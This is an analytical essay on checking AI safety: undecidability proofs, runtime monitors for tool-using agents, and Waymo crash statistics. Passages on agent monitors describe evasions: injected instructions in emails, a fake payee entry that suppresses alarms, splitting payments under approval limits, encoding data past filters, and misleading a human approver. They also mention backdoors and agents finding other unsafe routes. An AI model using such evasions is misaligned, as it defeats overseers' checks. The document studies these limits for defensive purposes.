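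For human behaviour, they propose listing what people might do rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for everything on the list. This suits the power grid, where engineers know roughly how much power customers could draw if they switched on everything they owned. It suits a medical adviser much less. Hardly any advice would pass if the list included patients who misread the dose, and leaving them out would let useful advice through but exclude those patients from the guarantee.

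Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal, as summarised by Dalrymple and colleagues, starts with simple hardware instead. They want sensors, memory chips and processors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering, and they would build larger systems from these parts. This would close a gap, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Possible early products include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Such devices limit what an AI can do, whatever its aims. A synthesiser can block a fixed list of sequences without a theory of disease, but this gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

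### Whose definition of harm

An overload is easy to define because an instrument can measure it. Harm is much harder to define, so the usual remedy is to specify something measurable that tends to accompany it. A company might use the number of complaints as a proxy for harm to its customers, but a capable system told to keep complaints down could do so by making it difficult to complain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources would fit several accounts of what people want.

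Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that "human values" do not define a single, stable target. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and what they want changes over time, in part perhaps because of AI. If people who use AI agents every day come to accept agents acting more independently, the agents will have changed the standard by which people judge them. The consequences of an action can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. If a new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related binding, the same help might be dangerous.

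Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs. They add that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. For the remaining choices, ARIA's programme includes work by social scientists on how affected people could deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over specifications.

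Großmann finds a related proposal, to align AI with principles that a fair process produces, more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. However, he thinks it replaces the problem of choosing values with the problem of defining a fair process. He is right, but societies already set limits on pollution and drug side effects through processes that many people dispute. His objection is weak against a rule about overloads. It is much stronger against a proof that an AI will act on human values in every situation, because such a proof would need a complete specification of those values.

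### What no verifier can do

Even with the world model and the specification settled, a computer would have to do the checking. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagine a verifier that reads any program's code and always correctly determines whether the program will ever produce a forbidden output. They then describe a program, M, that the verifier cannot judge correctly.

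1. M contains a copy of the verifier.
2. M runs the verifier on M's own code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique.
3. If the verdict is "safe", M produces a forbidden output.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", M produces only harmless outputs.

Both verdicts are wrong, so no such verifier can exist. Turing used similar reasoning to prove that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will finish. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

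Undecidability depends on unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. If a network takes an input of fixed size and always finishes, a verifier could in principle try every input, but the number of possible one-kilobyte inputs has more than 2,400 digits. A practical verifier would therefore need a shortcut, and complexity theory suggests that none always works. Katz and colleagues showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which data passes through once from input to output, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

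Yao (2025) concludes in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This implies that one harmful input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but a safe system may have no short proof of its safety. The argument starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true however its variables are set to true or false. For a formula with 40 variables, one could build a system that behaves safely on every assignment that makes the formula true and harmfully on every other. That system is safe only if the formula is true under all of the roughly 10¹² assignments. A fast method for verifying any such system would therefore also quickly decide whether any formula is always true, and nobody has found a way to do that despite decades of looking. The result assumes that the system is flexible enough to represent any such formula and that "safe" means safe on every input.

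*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that verifying safety isn't always easier when a developer cares about only one agent rather than every possible system. For some fixed agents, deciding whether they are safe is PSPACE-complete, even with trivial tools and hard constraints on what they do. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The theorem doesn't show that the agents people actually want to use are among them.

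Testing doesn't avoid these limits. According to Großmann's summary, Agarwal also shows that finite observations cannot generally certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs. Two systems can behave identically on every test so far and differ on the next input. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model with a planted backdoor, which is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

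All these results concern the worst case, and it is easy to read too much into them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) explains that they rule out a verifier for highly expressive systems that is infallible, complete (able to recognise every safe system) and tractable all at once. A gatekeeper doesn't need to be complete. It rejects the program M because M has no valid certificate, and doesn't have to decide whether M is safe.

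The verifier will also reject some safe systems, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states. The theorems don't establish how many, because that depends on the systems. For ACAS Xu the effect was moderate, since Reluplex failed to give an answer in only a few of its checks.

Yao draws a much stronger conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules, yet teaching a rule safely requires examples that cover all of it, which nobody could supply without already knowing the rule. But learned systems do generalise beyond their examples, though imperfectly, and designers can impose some rules without teaching them. Yao also argues that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems, but developers do not pick systems at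 random, so this does not show that they cannot build a safe one.

### Systems built so that someone can check them

Melo and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own proof. They argue that because nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, developers should build AI from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This approach can produce an unlimited number of provably aligned systems.

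Their simplest construction puts a filter after the network. Before each output is released, a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, checks it. If the judge rejects it, the filter substitutes a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge for every input, whatever the network does, so nobody has to analyse the network.

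The construction works only if the network always finishes, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A chatbot's reply always ends because the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens, but an agent that calls the same model in a loop until it marks the task as done might run forever. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter or similar device that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. For the computation, they suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰, which is generous, since a processor that checked a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to get through that many.

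They say that forcing a system to halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that checks only inputs and outputs also cannot predict what happens afterwards. It can reject a prescription above the maximum dose, but it needs a model of the patient to predict whether a permitted dose would harm them. The computational problem has a workable solution for systems designed to be checked, but that solution still depends on the world model and the specification.

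Finally, Großmann argues that success with one system wouldn't be enough. Suppose two certified controllers manage neighbouring power lines, and each certificate assumes that the load on the other line stays the same. If each controller relieves its own line by pushing power onto the other, both lines may overload even though both proofs are valid for their models. Capucci and Myers develop assume-guarantee reasoning, which is meant for situations like this. Each controller would have to guarantee a limit on the power it sends to the other line, and each proof would assume only what the other controller had guaranteed.

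That requires somebody to know which systems interact, and Großmann is mainly worried about interactions that nobody designed. He cites research on predictive policing in which extra officers sent to an area record more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. In another study, organisations made up of several AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though the models' developer had trained them to follow ethical principles. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they don't show that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned system.

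A simpler worry is that even rare failures add up when a system is widely used. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Großmann therefore wants to replace reliance on one-time certification with continuous monitoring of how AI affects society and repeated decisions about which uses to restrict. He doesn't claim that monitoring guarantees safety, because he thinks monitors also have fundamental limits.

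His title is stronger than his argument. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He objects that the guarantees in Guaranteed Safe AI depend on the specification and the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues say this themselves. The remaining dispute is over how much of the valuable work people want from advanced AI resembles balancing a power line rather than giving medical advice.

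## Software agents: checking written rules on every action

Invoice payments are easier to check than medical advice. Whether a payment is acceptable depends mostly on whether somebody has already approved it, and a program can check a log for that approval without a model of the supplier, the bank or the agent. Engineers have long used runtime monitors of this kind on other software, and since 2025 several research groups have adapted them to agents.

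### The payment rule, run by hand

Past-time temporal logic is a notation for rules about what has happened so far. In this notation, "no payment without a recorded approval" becomes

□ ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ◆ approve(x, a))

The box means "at every step", ∀x ∀a means "for every payee x and amount a", and the black diamond means "at this step or an earlier one". The full formula means that whenever a payment of amount a to x occurs, an approval for x and a has occurred by that step.

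A monitor can check this by storing the approved pairs of payee and amount and looking up each payment in that set, so it doesn't need to keep the whole log. Suppose the approval tool asks a manager and logs the answer, and an agent makes the following seven tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Approvals stored afterwards | Call allowed? | Verdict on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Alder's invoice for £400 | None | Yes | Inconclusive |
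| 2 | Get approval: Alder, £400 | Alder 400 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Pay Alder £400 | Alder 400 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4 | Read Birch's invoice for £900 | Alder 400 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 5 | Pay Birch £900 | Alder 400 | No | False |
| 6 | Get approval: Birch, £900 | Alder 400, Birch 900 | Yes | False |
| 7 | Pay Alder £400 again | Alder 400, Birch 900 | Yes | False |

The approval at step 6 comes too late to change the verdict on the run. Step 7 pays Alder a second time on one approval, and the monitor allows it because the formula only requires that an approval occurred at some point. A stricter rule would require that no payment of the same amount to the same payee has occurred since the last approval. The monitor would then delete each pair of payee and amount once the agent had used it. Matching on the invoice number would be better still, since a supplier may well send two invoices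 for £400.

Suppose the manager has approved £900 for Birch and the agent pays it as two sums of £450. The monitor finds no approval for £450 and reports two breaches, even though the manager approved the total. Splitting is more dangerous under another common rule, which requires approval only for payments above £500. Neither half exceeds the limit, so the agent can pay £900 without approval and without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the monitor would have to add up the payments to each payee over a week or a month.

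If the manager approves Birch's invoice by phone and nobody logs the approval, the monitor reports the payment as a breach, which is a false alarm. The monitor would miss a real breach if an unapproved payment were left out of the log.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The payment rule is a safety property, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. Any finite run could still go on to satisfy it, so no log is enough to show that it was violated. Alpern and Schneider, who gave the standard definition of liveness in 1985, proved that every property of runs combines a safety part and a liveness part. For example, "each approved invoice gets paid exactly once" requires that no invoice is paid twice, which is the safety part, and that each approved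 invoice is eventually paid, which is the liveness part.

In "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a system and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the run so far, so it can't enforce the rule "every approved invoice eventually gets paid". Halting the system over an unpaid invoice would guarantee that the invoice stays unpaid. In practice, adding a deadline often solves this. "Every approved invoice gets paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because a breach is visible in the log on day 31.

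The last column of the table never reads "true", and an "inconclusive" verdict doesn't help someone who must decide now whether to release a payment. A gate (a monitor that holds each call until it has checked it) therefore applies the narrower test in the fourth column. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns against confusing the two columns. A monitor that blocks every call once its verdict is false would block the payment to Birch even after the manager approves the invoice at step 6. A gate that rejects step 5, remembers the approvals and judges each new call separately would allow that payment. The rejected attempt should still be recorded in the audit log.

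Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every breach under four conditions:

- Every payment passes through the gate.
- The gate handles one payment at a time, so its record of completed payments is up to date.
- It rejects every payment that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, actually stops the payment.

The rule holds before the first payment. A blocked payment changes nothing, and a released one has passed the check, so the rule still holds after every step. Like the output filter of Melo and colleagues, the guarantee from this proof doesn't depend on the language model behind the agent.

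Each condition can fail in practice. If the agent submits two payments at once and the gate checks both before recording either, a single approval could release both, even under the stricter rule. An operator may also set the gate to let payments through when the monitor times out, so that business doesn't stop. Ferrando's software can hold tool calls that go through its wrapper, but it cannot control what happens inside a remote agent that receives part of the task.

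The log must also contain enough information to tell whether the rule was broken. If two histories produce the same log but only one of them breaks the rule, no monitor that reads only that log can judge both correctly. For example, if a log records "approved" without naming the payee, an approval for Alder looks the same as one for Birch.

### Rules written for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, a planned money transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The other possible responses are to stop, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan. The check runs before the action and takes milliseconds, much less than a language model usually needs to choose an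 action.

Researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the programs didn't contain the fault that the request had asked for. Without those two categories, the rate is 91 per cent, in line with the paper's claim of "over 90%". On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and allowed them.

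In tests with a household robot, rule checking cut the share of hazardous tasks it carried out to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79 per cent for breakages. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects from a list of things that may get wet. If a safe object is missing from that list, the robot refuses a harmless task, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden objects could let it pour liquid on a laptop and ruin it.

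The researchers wrote the coding agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks that appeared in the tests, so these good results show only that the rules work against dangers somebody has already described. The researchers also asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Newer models may write better rules.

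Translating rules into formal language is a more general weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A monitor enforces a mistranslated rule in the same way as a correct one, so a log with no violations may show only that the agent obeyed the wrong rule.

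### Warning before the breach

A rule check that triggers only when the next action would cause a breach may leave too little time to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An ordinary monitor reports a breach after ten minutes, although the danger began when the robot left the kitchen. ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to stay within the rule.

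It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of about 17 per cent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

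Suppose that, with the stove on, the robot finishes cooking and turns it off with probability 0.7 and leaves the kitchen with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the rule. If p is the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and q the chance from outside, then

p = 0.7 + 0.3q

q = 0.6p

so p is about 0.85 and q about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, the warning comes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it comes as soon as the stove is on, when the robot may have no intention of leaving.

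In the household tests, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent by adding a warning to the model's prompt, and the agent still completed 80 per cent as many tasks as it had without monitoring. The strictest version, which halts the task, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning. The model can ignore a warning, so it doesn't give the guarantee that blocking an action does.

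Wang and Wei also tried the method on seven simulated driving scenarios, using driving software that contains no language model. They turned traffic laws with deadlines into safety properties by adding a countdown. For example, when a traffic light turns green and the road is clear, the car has ten seconds to start moving, and the monitor records a violation if it doesn't. ProbGuard warned before the violation in every scenario, but at the loosest threshold the lead ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The monitor takes about a tenth of a second to run, so the shortest lead is useless. The strictest threshold raised the shortest lead to 0.77 seconds and the longest to 38.66, but it can cause false alarms.

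The probabilities came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario. Wang and Wei use a formula from earlier work for how many observations would guarantee a given accuracy, and acknowledge that 30 runs are far fewer than it requires. ProbGuard also doesn't update its model after deployment. If the agent or its surroundings change, the warnings may become unreliable, and operators would need something like Henzinger and colleagues' monitor to detect the change.

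### Formal monitors on recorded attacks

Few studies have tested temporal-logic monitors on attacks that other people designed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) does so using two public collections. AgentDojo contains recorded runs in which an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

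The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device's settings. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. No agent ran during the study, so they tested every rule on the same behaviour.

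Using the rules, MonPoly flagged the harmful final action in 347 of the STAC chains (71.8 per cent). Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number, so the misses probably don't come from bugs in MonPoly. On AgentDojo, the researchers measured detection on attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and false alarms on its runs without an attack.

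| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five general rules, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking: any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any unapproved outgoing message | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

A gate that stops 29 per cent of legitimate runs would be unusable in most offices, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for picking out runs for human review. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, because the overall figure comes from 123 runs without an attack and the banking figures come from 25.

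The main cause of the false alarms is that AgentDojo records no approvals. The general rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have flagged the same actions. Better logging wouldn't have helped, because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the user talks to the agent throughout, 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes something. None of the study's three collections of unsafe behaviour records real times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule such as "export only within 24 hours of consent".

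Monitoring can fail when log entries are wrongly counted as approvals. The researchers at first treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. This matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so adding a user to a Slack workspace suppressed every later alarm in that run. Neither this error nor a similar one was in the logic or the monitor, and correcting both raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

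The rules about unknown payees and contacts did better because they used information that the logs did contain. A payee counted as known if it had appeared earlier as a recipient or sender in account data. But an attacker who can write text that the agent reads can also imitate such data. When the researchers added one imitation entry to each run that the rule had flagged, 94 per cent of the banking alarms and 99 per cent of the office email alarms disappeared. They then changed the rule to trust a name only if it came from a lookup that the agent had actually made. After this change, the same trick never worked, and the rule lost no detections and raised no extra false alarms. Without the attack, both versions gave identical results, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. The new version would still fail if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

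*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies a similar principle to European data-protection law. Its monitor blocks a marketing email unless the customer has consented. A customer's message saying "I already agreed yesterday" doesn't count, because only the shop's opt-in system can record consent. The monitor also has to identify which personal data each message contains. When it did this perfectly, none of the test attacks succeeded. With a 10 per cent error rate, up to 12 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised false alarms in up to 16 per cent of harmless cases.

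Some harm does not show up in the sequence of actions. Kekatos and colleagues ran their general rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 24 per cent of the unsafe records and 16 per cent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harmful text, such as misinformation or bad advice.

Replaying old runs also can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from simulated missions, where four out of five refused attempts still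 ended in an outcome that complied with the rules. The monitor combines rules about time, place and the meaning of text. Its verdicts can be provisional or definite, so a component that only estimates what a text means cannot issue a definite refusal.

I wouldn't put much weight on either figure yet. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the nine main claims in their review at the lowest level of a standard scale, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

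### Rules without a ready test

The rule "the agent never deceives its user" is easy to write in the same notation:

□ ∀u ¬deceives(agent, u)

A log doesn't record what the model believes, so a monitor can't tell from the log alone whether the model is deceiving someone. A second model could read the transcript and judge, but the monitor's verdict would then be only as reliable as that model.

Developers can still check some narrower claims. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a program can verify from evidence that relies on the model's own report. If a coding agent reports that its changes pass the tests, software can run the tests again. If an agent cites a court case, software can look it up. Such rules would catch many false statements, whether or not the model meant to deceive, but would miss a misleading selection of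 true ones. Even these simple checks seem uncommon. Only two of the 12 agent systems examined in the paper documented that they require verifiable evidence before accepting a task as finished.

Rules can also be incomplete. A company that requires approval for payments might forget that its agent can issue refunds or change a supplier's bank details. Alfonseca and co-workers (2021) argue that no monitor can in general enforce the single rule "no action that causes harm", which would otherwise cover such gaps. According to Großmann's summary of their result, deciding at run time whether an action will cause harm is undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems.

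The reasoning resembles the proof that no program can verify every AI. Suppose an agent asks to run a program and then do something harmful once it finishes. The request leads to harm only if the program finishes. A monitor that always judged such requests correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The argument applies only if the agent can run any program without limits on time or memory, and the monitor must always answer and never be wrong. A real monitor can refuse any program without a time limit, though it will then refuse some harmless ones. The payment gate avoids the problem because it only looks up a pair in a finite list and doesn't predict what the payment will lead to.

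Filters inspect the text going into or out of a model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, a prompt can hide a request in a form that the model can unpack but a filter with less computing power cannot. The paper also describes settings in which filtering outputs is intractable. The results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and apply to filters that cannot look inside the model. They do not show that every filter fails on every model.

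A hidden instruction doesn't get round the payment rule, because the agent must still give the bank a readable payee and amount. But an agent could get round a ban on emailing customer records by encoding them. A rule limiting emails to known addresses is safer, because the mail system needs the real address. Where possible, it is therefore better to write rules about the parts of an action that other software must be able to read.

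Narrow rules also have drawbacks. Großmann cites research by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who argue that fixed policies either admit attacks that manipulate the context of a request or block legitimate requests. The rule about unknown payees had both problems in the banking results, missing 30 per cent of successful attacks and flagging 24 per cent of ordinary runs.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Suppose it gives the manager a false summary of Birch's invoice and the manager approves the payment. The monitor detects no breach, because the approval is genuine and the log is complete.

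## Driverless cars: simulated miles, recorded miles and rare failures

No check can block a fatal crash the way it can block a payment, so developers have to estimate how often crashes happen. Much of the evidence about driverless cars is therefore statistical. It is plentiful because these cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and a federal order requires their operators to report crashes.

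### How a company checks its fleet

Before new driving software is used on the road, engineers test it in simulated scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Waymo tests every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations, and presents the evidence in a safety case. Some scenarios come from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it sounds because software that keeps to the speed limit doesn't start the crashes that speeding drivers do.

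Outsiders can run such tests too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations.

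Engineers can also test new software on recordings from the road. Suppose a car slowed for a stopped school bus and then drove past it. Engineers can load the recorded scene into a simulator and see whether the new software makes the car wait. But the other road users in the recording don't react to the change. If the vehicle behind originally followed the car past the bus, it will now drive straight through the waiting car. Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that brake and swerve, but the result then depends on how well these imitate people.

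A simulation can also compare the software with a human driver. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The car's sensors measured the first two speeds, but the third is an estimate from Waymo's model.

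Waiting for crashes is a slow way to learn that something is wrong, so UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks developers to define safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting, ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters. The indicator is the rate measured on the road. If that rate exceeds one in 100,000, the evidence contradicts the claim, and the company has to reopen the part of the safety argument that relied on it, even if nobody has been hurt and the overall crash rate is falling.

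Two recalls in 2026 show how evidence from public roads can lead to restrictions on a driverless fleet. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix, and according to NHTSA, every affected car had this interim update by 20 April. After problems at construction zones, Waymo also restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

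### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

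p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To support the claim about school buses, a company would need about 300,000 encounters without an illegal pass.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a clean record to show that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

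3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because with one failure the upper bound on the death rate becomes 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

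By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Even with no deaths in crashes involving its cars, that total would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied much stricter requirements in 1993. For an airliner's flight controls, the usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and beforehand we considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance that it survives another t hours is then

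T / (T + t)

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing cannot establish such reliability before a system enters service. They also doubted that proofs, good development practice or experience with similar programs could make up the difference. Road safety is a more manageable problem because many cars run the same software at once and the human standard is much lower. At 25 miles an hour, one death per 92 million miles is one in about 3.7 million hours.

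All these formulas assume that the failure rate stays the same, but a software update can change it. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026) to 271.3 million in June 2026, an average of about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a release used for ten weeks would cover about 40 million miles. If those miles included no crash with a serious injury, the bound on the rate of such crashes would be 0.075 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. But even with no deaths, the same miles would be compatible with a death rate seven times the human one. Including miles from earlier releases tightens the bound, but this assumes that the update didn't make the driving worse.

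A new city weakens the evidence in a similar way. On the roads Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. The 3/n bound on its crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta miles alone are therefore too few to show that the cars are at least as safe there as human drivers, and any claim that they are safer relies on the record from other cities. Relying on that record may be reasonable for Atlanta, but it is less so for a city with heavy snow, since none of the cities in the comparison gets much.

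### Waymo's crash record

The comparison through June 2026 covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes every crash with the given outcome, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
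| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in those counts, but not for uncertainty in the human rate or mistakes in the comparison.

The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections,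 against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169.

The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo's newer cars explain little of the gap, at least in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. In that study, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

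The method has passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, though the researchers work at Waymo and use its data. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents too slight for an ordinary driver to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than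 that of human drivers.

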